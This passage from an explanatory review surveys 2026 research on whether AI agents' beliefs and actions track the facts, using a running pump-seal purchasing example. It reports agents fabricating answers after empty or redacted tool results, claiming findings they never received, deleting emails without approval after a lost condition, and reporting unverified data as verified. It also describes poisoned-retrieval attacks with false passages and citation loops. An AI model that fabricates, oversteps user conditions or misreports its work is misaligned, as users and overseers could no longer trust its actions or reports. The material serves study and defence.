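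The same index can result from errors in either direction. Suppose each link passes on every "yes" but turns 10% of "no" signals into "yes", as a record does when it lags behind sales. The product is still 0.59, but the agent believes the part is in stock for 41% of empty shelves. If each link instead turns 10% of "yes" signals into "no", the agent never orders a missing part but overlooks 41% of the parts that are in stock.

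Real agents can violate the assumptions behind this calculation. A stock record contains a count, a date and a source, not just a yes or no. Links can also fail together. If one power cut stops both the database and the search index from updating, the second failure does no further damage, so multiplying the links' indices overstates the loss. An agent can also bypass the chain by answering from its weights.

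A second source helps if it gets its information about the shelf independently. Suppose the agent can also use a chain that starts from a camera in the warehouse, with the same 20% error rate but unrelated mistakes. When the shelf is empty, both chains wrongly indicate "in stock" only about 4% of the time. But if the agent orders only when both indicate "in stock", it will order just 63% of the time when the seal is there. It does better to act on the chains' shared answer when they agree, which happens about two-thirds of the time, and to consult a third independent source when they don't. Its error rate is then about 11%, whether or not the seal is there.

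If the second source is a copy of the first, the two always agree and the error rate stays at 20%. Partial copying is harder to notice. Several websites may index and summarise stock separately but take their figures from the same database. An agent that consults many of them can average out the errors introduced in indexing and summarising, but it will still be wrong about 5% of the time because the database is wrong that often.

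### Empty, irrelevant and incomplete results

Many failures between a data source and an agent produce no error message. Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *SilentProbe*, sent queries to commercial data services and found that some treated a query as valid even when they could not interpret it. In one people-search service, a search for people at the level "vp" in companies of a certain size returned 28,417 results. The same search with "vice_president" returned none, because the service recognised only the abbreviation. When the researchers wrote the size range as "51-200" instead of "51,200", the service ignored it and returned 160,884 people, the same number as with no size range.

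A purchasing agent could make either mistake. It might search for "pump gasket", get no results because the supplier's term is "pump seal", and conclude that the part is unavailable. Or the service might ignore the "in stock only" filter and list a seal that has sold out.

Li and colleagues then gave twelve models ordinary questions to answer using live services, including some whose documentation did not list all the accepted terms. In 94 runs, the last response contained no rows. The agents told the user that nothing existed in 41% of these runs, including 28% where they expressed no doubt, and made up a figure in another 12%. In only 11 runs did an agent try a different term before answering, and none of those attempts found the data. The researchers designed these tasks to cause trouble, so the percentages don't show how often agents make such mistakes in ordinary use. The remedy was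 cheap. On the parameter that every model had got wrong, listing the accepted terms in the tool's machine-readable description cut failures from 88 out of 88 to 0 out of 89. (The researchers are affiliated with the company whose gateway they used to reach the services, and the gateway enforces such lists.)

An empty result is good evidence of absence only if the search would probably have found the item had it been there. But suppose the seal is in stock 99% of the time, and the search misses 5% of parts that are in stock but never returns one that isn't. After an empty result, there is still an 83% chance that the seal is in stock, because it was so likely to be there before the search.

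Search engines that rank text have the opposite problem: they return the closest passages even when none answers the question. Chandradevan, Ghosh and Selvendran (2026) studied this in *Search Engines Never Say No*, using 557 questions and an index of 21 million Wikipedia passages. For each question, they removed every passage that contained the answer and let the agents search what remained. In 65% of their wrong answers, the agents copied words from an irrelevant passage. Claude Opus 5.5 answered wrongly about half the time under the researchers' strict scoring, answered correctly from memory about 41% of the time, and almost never admitted that it didn't know.

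The researchers then changed the search tool so that it reported finding nothing reliable. Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-32B and Claude Haiku 4.5 declined to answer 84% of the time on average, up from 24%. But the rate for Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 rose only from 1.4% to 3.2%, because they kept answering from memory. The chain model fails here because the belief comes from the weights and the search result hardly affects it. Answering from memory can work for settled encyclopedia facts, but not for this morning's stock count, which the weights cannot contain.

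Partial results can mislead in the same way. *WorkBench Revisited* (2026) describes a search tool with a documented limit of five results. When a search returned five calendar events, the model treated them as the complete list. A purchasing agent that sees five warehouses without the seal may likewise miss a sixth that has it.

Even when the right record comes back, its contents may be unusable. In *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026) had tools return bad responses to questions such as how many units of a part were in stock. They counted an answer as dishonest if it stated a value that the response could not support or gave a false reason for not answering. With a typical deployment prompt, Gemini 2.5 Flash, by then an older model, gave no dishonest answers when the response had the status "error". When the status was "ok" but the tool had replaced the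 value with "[REDACTED]", 45% of its answers were dishonest, compared with 19% for outdated or expired values and 8% for empty results. The model reported failures reliably when the software flagged them, but often missed them when it had to infer them from the contents.

### What summaries leave out

An agent that works for hours can fill the model's input with tool results and its own reasoning. The software then replaces much of that text with a summary, a step developers call context compaction. *Context Compaction Theory* (2026) points out that information the summary discards no longer reaches the model later in the session. The assumption that each stage depends only on the one before is therefore quite realistic here, unless the agent fetches the information again.

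Summaries tend to keep the claim and drop the words that show how far to trust it. *Explicit, Not Longer* (Kwon, 2026) cites Kwon's earlier study of notes written to agents' memories. In that study, 55% of notes based on conversational hearsay lost the signs of how well supported the claim was, compared with 7% of notes based on business email.

Kwon then tested whether the form of a note affects what survives. Each of 60 claims appeared in two versions with the same content. One version put the source and degree of certainty in brackets after the claim, and the other put them on separate lines with labels such as "SOURCE" and "CERTAINTY". A model compressed each note along with several unrelated ones, and a reader that had not seen the original judged what was left. These are the results for Claude Haiku 4.5 when it had 25 words for eight notes:

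| What the compressed memory contained | Details in brackets | Details in labelled lines |
|---|---|---|
| The claim, still qualified | 21% | 44% |
| The claim as a bare fact | 28% | 11% |
| No trace of the claim | 52% | 45% |

Across the two tightest word limits, about 15 percentage points more of the claims kept their qualifications with labelled lines, on both Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5. A second set of 60 claims, with a prediction registered in advance, gave nearly the same result on Haiku. Padding the bracketed version with extra words didn't help. The labels worked badly when sources disagreed, because each note had room for only one source. They made little difference when the model had more space.

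An agent that reads "40 units, according to the clerk on Tuesday, not confirmed" has a reason to check before ordering, which it would not have if it read only "40 units". A wrong date can be as harmful as a missing one. *The Memory Trust Gap* (Hu and Ramachandran, 2026) found that some models were much more likely to act on an outdated note when its date was newer than the current record's.

Summaries also lose conditions on what the agent may do, which breaks the link between belief and action. In an example from *Lost in Context Compaction* (2026), the summary left out a user's condition, and the agent then deleted 10 emails without approval. In a test that paired naturally occurring user conditions with the work records of coding agents, at most 28.6% of the conditions survived compaction. If a purchasing agent lost an instruction to order only after the supplier confirms by phone, it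 would order too early, even if its belief about the stock was as accurate as before.

But these losses don't always lower an agent's scores. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) reports that two models with room for a million tokens (roughly, word fragments) performed about equally well on long tasks whether compaction began at 160,000 tokens or at 380,000. This is compatible with the earlier results because an agent that forgets what is in a file can often open it again, and a test that scores only the finished work may not detect that the agent forgot a condition. The purchasing agent can also look up the stock again if the summary still gives it a reason to.

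### Memory that gets worse as the agent rewrites it

An agent that keeps notes for months may rewrite them hundreds of times, and each rewrite adds another step between the fact and the agent's action. Many memory systems rewrite notes by design, through a process called consolidation, which turns records of past work into short, general lessons.

Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, tested consolidation under favourable conditions. They chose 19 abstract grid puzzles that GPT-5.4 had solved without any memory, gave it the correct solutions, and had it write lessons about the puzzles. The model still solved every puzzle when it wrote the lessons from all 19 at once, but its accuracy fell to about 53% by the tenth round when it updated its memory after each puzzle.

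They also let four newer models manage their own memories through a coding agent that could inspect, revise and delete entries:

| Model | Solved without memory | Best result with memory | After 400 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 78% | 80% | 68% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 40% | 58% | 48% |
| GLM 5.2 | 22% | 44% | 22% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 28% | 40% | 18% |

All four models improved at first and then declined. GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro ended up worse than with no memory, GLM 5.2 returned to its starting level, and Claude Sonnet 5 kept some of its gain.

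To find the cause, the researchers restricted what GPT-5.4 could do at each update. It solved 43% of puzzles when it could rewrite old lessons and 50% when it could only add new ones. It solved 70% when it could not see the old lessons while writing new ones, which suggests that early mistakes had been spreading to later lessons. Keeping the original records without writing any lessons worked best, at 77%, so some information was lost the first time the model summarised a puzzle.

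One common fault was that a lesson lost the conditions under which it applied. The percentages above are for lessons about puzzles, not stock counts, so they don't carry over to a purchasing agent. But a purchasing agent can lose a fact's conditions in the same way. It might learn that a supplier delivers the next day and forget that this holds only for orders placed before noon.

Agents also vary from run to run, which can look like damage from memory. *Don't Just Trust Your Memory* (2026) measured how often agents with memory failed at tasks they had solved without it. With existing memory methods, they failed about as often as agents that tried again without memory, or more often. A system that linked lessons to the evidence behind them reduced the failure rate with memory from 6.5% to 4.5%. But chance does not explain the decline that Zhang and colleagues found. They repeated their experiment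 ten times on 33 puzzles, and average accuracy fell from 58.5% without memory to 38.5% after ten rounds of consolidation.

### When memory loses the source of a claim

Consolidation can preserve a claim exactly and still lose its source. *When Memory Becomes Authority* (Zhan, Guo and colleagues, 2026) measures this with AuthMem-Bench, a benchmark of 350 pairs of conversation histories. Both histories in a pair contain the same claim, for example that the user lives in Seattle, and lead to the same later task, such as updating the user's profile. In one, the user states the claim. In the other, the claim comes from another source, such as a third party's report or the assistant's own suggestion, and the user never endorses it. The agent should act on the claim only in the first case.

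The researchers tested seven methods of writing memories with each of seven models. In 48 of the 49 combinations, the model stored some unendorsed claims with more authority than their source had. The remaining combination avoided this only by storing none of them. On average, the models left out 74% of the unendorsed claims, stored 18% with too much authority, and stored 8% in a way that kept their limits clear. When the researchers required the models to keep the claims, the share stored with too much authority was 56%. It fell to 10% when they also told the models to preserve the speaker, the degree of certainty and any endorsement.

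Agents then received memories that contained the claim but not its source. They took the prohibited action in 50.3% of the unendorsed cases and the same action in 49.4% of the cases where the user had authorised it, so the Youden's index from authorisation to action was about zero. Mentioning the source in the memory's text reduced prohibited actions to 40.5%, and adding a separate label for what the memory could authorise reduced them to 2.7%. In a complete system, from conversation to action, model-assigned labels cut prohibited actions from 59 out of 350 to none, and the agent completed as many authorised tasks as before.

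AuthMem-Bench tests permission rather than truth, and a claim that no one has endorsed may well be true. Its rules rank the user's word above a tool's output. That makes sense for a home address but not for a stock count, where the inventory database is usually the better source. In both cases, though, an agent that has lost track of where its claims came from cannot tell which ones to rely on.

### Semantic laundering

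The connection can also break when software credits a claim to a source it didn't come from. *Semantic Laundering in AI Agent Architectures* (Romanchuk and Bondar, 2026) uses the term "semantic laundering" for cases where a poorly supported claim passes through a trusted interface and is then treated as an observation, although no step added evidence or applied a validated rule of inference. In the paper's example, an agent calls a tool named "risk_expert", which passes the question to a second language model. The model answers "High risk", and the software records this answer in the same way as a reading from a database. Similarly, a purchasing agent might have a tool called "check_availability" that only asks a model whether that type of seal is usually in stock.

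Romanchuk and Bondar divide tools into three classes. Observers, such as sensors and database queries, report on the outside world. Computations, such as sorting and filtering, transform observations by fixed rules. Generators, such as language models, produce new claims, which they argue a system should never treat as observations. They also offer a theorem, which states that circular justification is inevitable if a system

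1. treats the agent's claims and tool outputs as interchangeable,
2. accepts every tool's output as an observation, and
3. lets claims generated by models affect which claims it asserts.

Suppose the agent guesses that the seal is in stock, and the tool's model agrees. The system then counts the second guess as evidence for the first. A better model in the tool would not fix this, since its answer would still be a guess. The paper's conclusion follows almost directly from its assumptions, and the paper contains no experiments, so it describes a design fault without showing how common the fault is.

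The earlier calculation about second sources shows why this fault matters. If the agent's model and the tool's model learned from similar text, their agreement may be little better as evidence than agreement between a source and its copy. Neither model's guess would change if someone emptied the shelf this morning. Sorting tools into classes does not prevent all bad observations, though. The people-search service that ignored the size range counts as an observer under this scheme, but its results still did not answer the question.

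Memory can also make a guess look like a record. If the agent writes "the seal is probably in stock" and a later summary drops "probably", the next session starts with an unqualified claim that the seal is in stock. A model can also invent an observation. Search-R1, a model trained to use search, kept answering after Chandradevan and colleagues' tool returned a refusal instead of results. In 72% of its wrong answers after such refusals, its reasoning described a finding it had never received.

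### Poisoned retrieval

An attacker can break the path deliberately, for example by changing every page the agent retrieves to show "40 units", whatever is on the shelf. The link from the record to the passage then has an index of 0, and so does the whole path. Even an agent that is fully sensitive to the passages it retrieves is then insensitive to the facts.

Zhan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Adversarial Environments Mislead Agentic AI?*, studied less extreme attacks using POTEMKIN, a system that sits between an agent and its tools and alters what the tools return. They ran more than 11,000 tasks on five agents: GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3 70B, Qwen2.5 72B and DeepSeek-V3. In about half of these, the agents had to judge whether claims were true. Without interference, 7.9% of their verdicts were wrong. The error rate rose to 40.2% when one of the ten retrieved passages was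 false, 55.8% when three were and 57.9% when five were, so an attacker can mislead an agent without controlling most of what it reads.

Five newer models did only slightly better. When half of the passages were false, they got an average of 42.5% of their verdicts wrong, with error rates from 26.3% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 52.4% for DeepSeek-V3.2.

The wording of the false passages also mattered. In the original five agents, a neutral news style led to wrong verdicts 54.8% of the time, compared with 42.4% for formal text with citations and 36.9% for hedged rumours. But distrust of hedging made the agents less accurate about true claims. They wrongly rejected 14.5% of true claims with wording like "results suggest" and 6.8% of those with wording like "results prove". Hedging did not make false claims much easier to detect. The samples were small, and the percentages for single agents suggest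 about 15 claims per wording. If the pattern holds, a summary that keeps the word "unconfirmed" could lead an agent to reject a true stock report.

In most of the other runs, POTEMKIN planted fake academic papers that cited one another in loops. Agents followed a citation into the fake papers in 59% of the runs that varied the loop's length, and in those runs they spent about half of their retrieval steps there. The loops disrupt an agent's actions without giving it a false belief about the world. An agent's resistance to false passages did not predict its resistance to loops.

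One defence against false passages is to make the agent trust retrieved text less, but this also weakens its response to real changes. Suppose the page is always correct, but the agent ignores it half the time and believes "in stock" regardless. The index from shelf to belief then falls from 1 to 0.5, and the agent misses half of the empty shelves. Consulting another source avoids this trade-off only if the attacker does not also control that source.

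## What do current agents do when a stored fact has changed?

Beliefs can also become false without any attacker, because the world changes and the agent's information doesn't. For *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study by the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC, journalists at 22 public broadcasters asked the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity about the news in May and June 2025. Pope Francis had died in April and Leo XIV had succeeded him, but ChatGPT, Gemini and Copilot all gave answers naming Francis as the current Pope, and Copilot's answer included the date of his death.

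The journalists found significant accuracy problems in 20% of 2,709 answers, and outdated information was one of the most common faults. An assistant may fail to find the new fact, fail to recognise that it replaces an old one, or recognise this and still not act on it. In an answer about bird flu, Copilot relied on a BBC article from 2006 and claimed that a vaccine trial was under way in Oxford. Gemini described Donald Trump's re-election as a possibility, although the White House page it cited had the correct information. Much stronger models have since replaced the ones in the study (ChatGPT was running GPT-4o), but researchers have found all three failures in newer models too.

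### Changes that nobody announces

People rarely tell an assistant that something they said months ago is no longer true. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models infer this, using 400 scenarios in which a user's later remark makes an earlier one out of date without explicitly contradicting it.

In a direct conflict, both remarks concern the same thing. For example, a user who said they live in Seattle later mentions setting up utilities for a new apartment in Portland. In a propagated conflict, the later remark concerns something else, and the model has to infer how it affects the earlier one. For example, a user who said they cycle to work every day later mentions having broken a leg. For the purchasing agent, an email quoting a six-week wait for the pump seal would conflict directly with Tuesday's note of 40 units, while news of a flood at the supplier's warehouse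 would create a propagated conflict.

The researchers hid the two remarks among unrelated conversations, up to 150,000 tokens in all, and tested each scenario with three separate queries. One asked directly whether the old fact still held, for example whether the user still cycles to work. Another took the old fact for granted and requested a bicycle maintenance plan, since the user rides every day. The last came from the user, who asked for a commuting plan for the week without mentioning the bicycle or the leg. These are the success rates for three of the models:

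| Model and type of conflict | Notices the change | Resists the false premise | Acts on the update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, direct | 92% | 30% | 71% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, propagated | 69% | 14% | 55% |
| Qwen3.5-27B, direct | 76% | 4% | 39% |
| Qwen3.5-27B, propagated | 42% | 3.5% | 23% |
| GPT-5.4, direct | 35% | 2% | 29% |
| GPT-5.4, propagated | 9% | 2% | 17% |

Gemini 3.1 Pro did best of all the models, with 55.2% overall, compared with 31.3% for Qwen3.5-27B and 15.7% for GPT-5.4. All three date from March 2026 or earlier, so today's best models may do better.

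The table gives another reason not to rely on asking an agent what it believes. Gemini almost always answered correctly when asked whether a direct change had happened, but when a request assumed the old fact, Gemini accepted it 70% of the time. For example, the purchasing agent might correctly tell its owner that the seal is no longer in stock, but if the owner then writes "since we can get the seal tomorrow, book the fitter", the agent might still book the fitter.

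Some of the propagated conflicts are ambiguous. In one, a user who has got used to the pace of life in Portland later mentions finding a bark scorpion in a boot after relentless dry heat drove it indoors. The benchmark treats this as showing that the user no longer lives in Portland, but someone on a long trip to Arizona could say the same. It might be reasonable for a model to keep the earlier belief until it has more evidence. Language models wrote the scenarios, although human experts checked and edited them.

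These models had both remarks in their input, so they did not need to retrieve anything. Chao and colleagues also tested five existing memory systems that had to retrieve stored information. All five used GPT-4o-mini, which scored 8.7% without a memory system. Four scored slightly less than that, and the best, LightMem, scored 17.8%.

LightMem retrieved the new evidence for 77.5% of the direct questions and 67.8% of the users' requests. When it had retrieved that evidence, it still failed on 56.1% of the direct questions, 78.6% of the requests and 99% of the queries with a false premise. These figures and its overall accuracy imply that about two-thirds of its failures on direct questions and requests happened after it had retrieved the new evidence.

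The trouble started when LightMem stored the evidence. It recalled the matching old entry 60.5% of the time, but judged that only 3.3% of these entries needed an update. The old and new entries then sat side by side in memory, and for direct questions the old one ranked first in 88.2% of searches. (CUPMEM, the researchers' own prototype, which decides whether old entries are still valid when new evidence arrives, scored 68% with the same model.)

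### Old and new statements side by side

STALE requires inference, but models can choose an outdated statement even when the prompt makes clear which one is newer. *When Retrieval Is Not Enough* (Poikarayil, Babu and colleagues, 2026) used a benchmark of numbered statements in which a higher number replaces a lower one on the same subject. With a keyword search over 455 statements, Qwen2.5-7B answered 45% of 100 questions correctly when it received about four statements and 32% when it received about 34. The newest relevant statement was always included, so the model's difficulty was in using it.

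To isolate the effect of the outdated statement, the researchers gave each model exactly four statements for each of 74 questions. One version contained the current statement and three unrelated ones, and the other replaced one of the unrelated statements with the outdated one. With the outdated statement included, accuracy fell from 100% to 44.6% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 100% to 87.8% for the newer Qwen3-14B. In all 50 cases where a right answer became wrong, the model chose the outdated value.

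Age may not be the reason, though. The benchmark's updates are often false in the real world. In one example, an early statement correctly names Pierre Beaumarchais as the author of *The Marriage of Figaro*, and a later one names Thomas Kyd. The model's weights therefore support the outdated statement but not the update. Poikarayil and colleagues acknowledge that their test cannot separate the two influences. An agent could also have an outdated memory that its weights support, for example if a well-known product with years of favourable reviews in the training text went out of production last week.

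Some of the benchmark's official answers also break its own rule that newer statements override older ones. In *Bookkeeping, Composition, or Unreachable Gold?*, Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) wrote a program that applies this rule mechanically, and it got only 80.25% of the questions right. For 67 of the questions it missed, the official answer depended on statements that later ones had replaced. One such answer relied on New Delhi being the capital of India after an update had changed the capital to Grosseto. A model that updates perfectly would lose points on these questions, so the benchmark's overall scores understate how well models update. The experiment with four statements largely avoids this problem, because both models answered every question correctly when the outdated statement was absent.

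A model's weights can also contain two versions of a fact. *Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer* (2026) examined four open-weight models, the largest with about 8 billion parameters, and reports that they sometimes preferred an older fact even though they could produce the newer one when the prompt gave a cue about time. The rate of such conflicts was between 4% and 10%, excluding facts that a model had never learned.

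### Notes that look newer than they are

When two records disagree, trusting the more recent one is usually sensible, but a record's date may be wrong. Hu and Ramachandran, whose finding about misdated notes came up earlier, tested four Qwen3 models (0.6, 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters) on tasks such as booking a meeting room. Each task had three options, and an outdated note in memory pointed to a wrong one.

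In 150 of the scenarios, the note was the only source of information, and the models followed it between 92% and 100% of the time. Their beliefs were insensitive to the facts only because nothing in their input suggested that anything had changed, so this is hard to count against them.

The other 150 scenarios also included the current value from an authoritative source, such as the office calendar. The three larger models almost never followed a plain outdated note here, and the smallest followed it 19% of the time. The researchers then made the note more convincing in several steps, for example by giving it a newer date than the calendar entry. The 0.6B model followed the most convincing version 63% of the time, the 4B model 93% and the 8B model 100%.

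To find out which features mattered, they varied four of them independently, giving 16 combinations. The table shows how many percentage points each feature added to the rate at which a model followed the outdated note, averaged over the other features:

| Change to the outdated note | 0.6B | 1.7B | 4B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dated newer than the current value | +26 | +15 | +52 | +56 |
| Label identifying it as a note removed | +23 | +39 | +30 | +32 |
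| Official-sounding source | +13 | +11 | +12 | +14 |
| Placed before the current value | +22 | −1 | −14 | −11 |

A date one day newer than the calendar entry was enough to produce nearly the whole effect. Restoring the label removed the effect of that one-day difference. In a separate check, the larger models read the dates correctly, so they were probably applying a sensible rule to false information. Software can easily introduce a false date by accident, for instance by stamping the purchasing agent's note with the time it was last rewritten instead of the time someone last counted the seals.

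Llama models with 3 and 8 billion parameters were also much more likely to follow a note with a newer date. Hu and Ramachandran tested no larger models, so their results don't show whether frontier models make the same mistake. Their "calendar" was a line of text in the prompt, not a tool the model could call.

The researchers tried two remedies. Attaching the source and time to each item raised the 8B model's accuracy from 41% to 95% and the 4B model's from 37% to 90%, but the two smaller models reached only 79% and 72%. Removing the outdated item before the model saw it brought all four models to at least 95%, but the researchers already knew which item was outdated, which a working system would have to determine for itself.

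A system that updates its stored facts may also delete facts that are still true. *StaleBench* (2026) tested a memory system in which a model reviews the five stored facts most similar to each new statement and keeps, rewrites or deletes each one. The system gave outdated answers only 1.3% of the time, but its searches returned no version of 13.3% of the facts. The model had deleted facts about other subjects that the new statements didn't affect.

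### Knowing when to look

An agent with web search can look for changes itself, provided it realises that something may have changed. *BlindToChange* (Phukan, Goyal and Pruthi, 2026) tested this on eight frontier models, including Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The test used events from after each model's training data ended, such as the death of the computer scientist Tony Hoare in March 2026. A direct question was whether Hoare was alive. An indirect request was for veteran British computer scientists who had criticised early programming languages and could write a foreword for a new book, with no mention of Hoare.

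At high reasoning effort, nearly all the models answered at least 96.5% of the direct questions about deaths correctly. On the indirect requests, accuracy was lower by a median of 27.5 percentage points at high effort and 40.5 points at low effort. The gap was smaller for people who had left public office, at 15 points with high effort and 18.7 with low effort, perhaps because the models have learned that officeholders change.

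The researchers kept only requests for which a model without search named the person every time, so leaving the person out was good evidence that the model had discovered the change. Because of this selection, the figures don't show how often agents recommend dead people in ordinary use.

Most failures occurred because the model didn't check whether the fact had changed. When the researchers gave all the models the same search tool, this caused more than 75% of the failures on requests about deaths in 13 of 15 combinations of model and effort. At low effort, GPT-5.4 didn't search for 58.5% of a common set of these requests. At high effort, it searched for 97.5% of the requests about deaths and was the most accurate model. Claude Opus 4.7 didn't search for 23% of them even at high effort, and was the least accurate. When it searched as often as the other models, it was nearly as accurate as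 they were.

Similarly, a purchasing agent would probably check whether a pump seal is in stock, because stock obviously changes, but it might never check whether the supplier is still in business.

### News that arrives after a decision

Checking before a decision is not always enough, since the facts may change before the agent carries it out. Merimi, Bakkali and Sakat (2026), in *Fresh at Decision, Stale at Action*, show that this sets a limit on how far fresh evidence can help. If a fact changes at a constant rate λ, the probability that it still holds when the agent acts is at most

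e^(−λ × time between decision and action)

Suppose the seal's availability changes once every ten days on average, and the order goes through two days after the agent decides to place it. Even if the stock reading was correct when the agent decided, the chance that it still holds is at most e^(−0.2), or about 82%. The agent can improve on this only with information that arrives during those two days.

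The researchers simulated such decisions using fictional restaurants, trains and other options. In one test, news published after the decision made the chosen option unusable in 48 of 75 cases. Shortly before it was too late to switch, the software gave the model the original evidence and any news the software had selected, and prompted it to keep or replace its choice. Without the news, every model was correct only in the 27 cases (36%) where the original choice should have stood. With all the news published since the decision, an average of 128 items, accuracy was 100% for GPT-6.1 Sol, 96% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 79% for Qwen3-235B.

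GPT-6.1 Sol is newer than any model in STALE, but the tasks also differ. The news items stated the disruptions plainly, and the software prompted the model to reconsider. These conditions seem to help even when the model has to work out the consequence. In another test, some news items named only something the option depended on, such as a substation that supplied electricity to the restaurant's district. The background facts stored with the decision included the link between them. Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose correctly 99.2% of the time when it received only related news.

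The weaker models tended to overreact. When given only related news, Qwen3-235B and Ministral 8B abandoned every decision where the disruption would end before the planned activity began. In Nozick's terms, this is a failure of adherence, because the models gave up a belief that was still true. A purchasing agent with the same fault would cancel its order after reading about a warehouse closure that had ended the day before.

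### Finding the change, recognising it and acting on it

Frontier models seldom have trouble finding a new fact once they look for it. In BlindToChange, they failed mainly because they didn't look. In STALE, the new evidence was already in the input, but models sometimes failed to notice the change, or noticed it and failed to act on it. The proportion of each failure depended on the type of conflict. Gemini 3.1 Pro failed to notice 8% of direct changes when asked about them, but failed to act on 29%. Even if every change it missed also led to a failure to act, more than two-thirds of its failures to act involved changes it could recognise. For propagated changes, it failed to notice 31% and failed to act on 45%, so poor recognition could account for about two-thirds of the failures to act.

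Results on longer tasks are similarly mixed. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) examined failed runs and found that in 68 of them, or 72%, the record contained evidence against the mistaken belief or action before the failure became visible. In 41 of the 68, no agent mentioned the evidence. In 19, an agent acknowledged it but carried on anyway. For example, an agent responsible for checking results noted that some distances were "simulated" but still reported the gyms in question as verified. Agents acted on the evidence in only seven runs. These figures cover only failed runs, so they don't show how often agents correct themselves successfully. In the failed runs, an agent stuck in a loop typically chose a different next action but kept the belief that had caused the loop, and soon got stuck again.

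Reasoning just before acting can help an agent use what it has read. In *Computation, Not Memory*, Mouseli and Moayedi (2026) had Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-9B move files while other events locked and unlocked them. Each announcement identified the file whose lock had switched but not whether it was now locked, so the model had to work that out from the history. Reasoning before each action accounted for most of the reduction in commands that violated a lock. An accurate table of the current locks did not have the same effect, so correct, up-to-date information did not replace reasoning about what it meant for the next action.

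## How can one test whether an action depends on the right evidence?

An agent can take the right action without good evidence for it. Suppose the supplier's live page and Tuesday's note both show 40 pump seals, the purchasing agent orders one, and it arrives. One can't tell from the successful order whether the agent relied on the page, the note or neither. *From Evidence to Action* (Lin, Cao and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that refunds a duplicate charge. The agent may choose the right charge and amount without having checked that the charge was a duplicate.

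A tester can find out what an action depends on by changing one piece of evidence, holding everything else fixed, and comparing the agent's actions over many runs. If the agent orders the seal just as often when the page is changed to show "0 units", its orders don't depend on the page. Comparing the agent's stated beliefs with its actions can't show whether the orders depend on the page, because both may come from the same bad note.

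### Edits that should and should not change the action

A good agent changes its action when a relevant fact changes, and keeps the same action when only the wording, the order or an unauthorised source changes. Software engineers use the same idea in metamorphic testing, where they specify how a change in the input should affect the output, without having to know the correct output. *From Untestable to Testable* (2026) gives two such rules for language models. Paraphrasing the input should leave the output the same, while swapping two things in an asymmetrical relation should reverse the relation the model predicts. Similarly, if a tester swaps the stock counts of two parts, the purchasing agent should change which one it orders.

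*Semantic Invariance in Agentic AI* (2026) adds other changes that an agent should ignore, such as reordering logically independent facts or changing the business setting around a problem. *ReliabilityBench* (2026) compares the final state of the system, such as a booked meeting, rather than the agent's wording or intermediate actions, because an agent may reach the same result by different steps.

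Paraphrases can change the meaning by accident. If "40 units on hand" is reworded as "up to 40 units available", the shelf could be empty, so an agent that checks before ordering has not made a mistake.

### A protocol with two error rates

For the purchasing agent, the test could go as follows:

1. Write down which facts should affect the order and which sources the agent may rely on.
2. Save everything the agent has in its input just before it decides, and run it many times from that point without any edits.
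3. Change one relevant fact, and run the agent the same number of times.
4. Undo that edit, make one irrelevant change, and run the agent again. Repeat this for each kind of irrelevant change.

Suppose the factory owner has decided that only the supplier's own stock figure counts, and the tester gets these results from 100 runs of each version:

| What the agent reads | Should it order? | Orders |
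|---|---|---|
| Page shows "40 units" (no edit) | Yes | 95 |
| Page shows "0 units" | No | 12 |
| Page shows "forty in stock" | Yes | 94 |
| Page comes after Tuesday's note, not before it | Yes | 93 |
| An anonymous comment claims the seal is discontinued | Yes | 71 |

The *missed-change rate* is how often the agent keeps its old action when it should change, here 12%. The *false-change rate* is how much more often it abandons the right action after an irrelevant edit than with no edit. This is 1 percentage point for the new wording, 2 for the new order and 24 for the comment. Reporting these separately is better, because their average of 9 points would hide how often anonymous comments change the agent's action. Both error rates are necessary, since an agent that always orders has a false-change rate of zero even though it ignores the evidence.

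The runs without edits matter because agents vary even when nothing changes. Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, measured this in a simulated back office for an online retailer. To test whether replacing one action could rescue a failed run, they restored the exact state before that action and let the agent continue five times with the replacement and five times with its original action. They then subtracted the original action's success rate from the replacement's. Before scoring, they replayed 143 runs to check whether each would end the same way. They discarded 40 because the outcome was too unstable, even though they had included a failure only if the agent failed at least two out of three fresh attempts.

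Small samples can also miss rare errors. If an agent places no bad orders in 30 runs, the upper 95% confidence limit on its rate of bad orders is still almost 10%. Lowering that limit to 1% takes about 300 runs without a bad order.

### Taking evidence away

Deleting evidence can reveal faults that contradicting it does not. Lin and colleagues built simulated workplace tasks and chose 43 that called for one action, such as a refund. They tested DeepSeek-V4-Flash, GLM-5.2 and Qwen3.8-Flash, each with its own agent software. When the researchers made one decisive record unavailable, the agents still acted in 46.5% to 53.5% of runs. In 65 of the 66 runs where an agent acted without the record, the agent called the tool that should have returned it, though not necessarily before acting.

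Contradiction had a stronger effect. In the 22 tasks where the researchers could change a record to rule out the action, doing so made the agents act less often by 54.5 to 70 percentage points. A purchasing agent might therefore pass a test in which the page shows "0 units" and still order when the page fails to load. The agents also acted less often when the requester claimed that someone had already checked the missing record and found it satisfactory. They acted in 6, 10 and 6 of the 43 tasks, down from 23, 20 and 23 when the record was merely missing. An explicit warning that missing evidence doesn't imply safety had no clear effect.

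Taking away good evidence can also expose a dependence on bad evidence. In *Auditing Provenance Sensitivity in LLM Agent Action Selection*, Liao, Huang and colleagues (2026) used 450 tasks in which a model had to choose a tool and fill in its arguments. Each task mixed evidence the model was authorised to use with other material, such as outdated memories and untrusted notes. They looked for cases where a model was right with all the evidence, wrong after they removed one authorised piece, and right again after they also removed the unauthorised competing material. This happened in 2.4% of 12,120 comparisons across four models.

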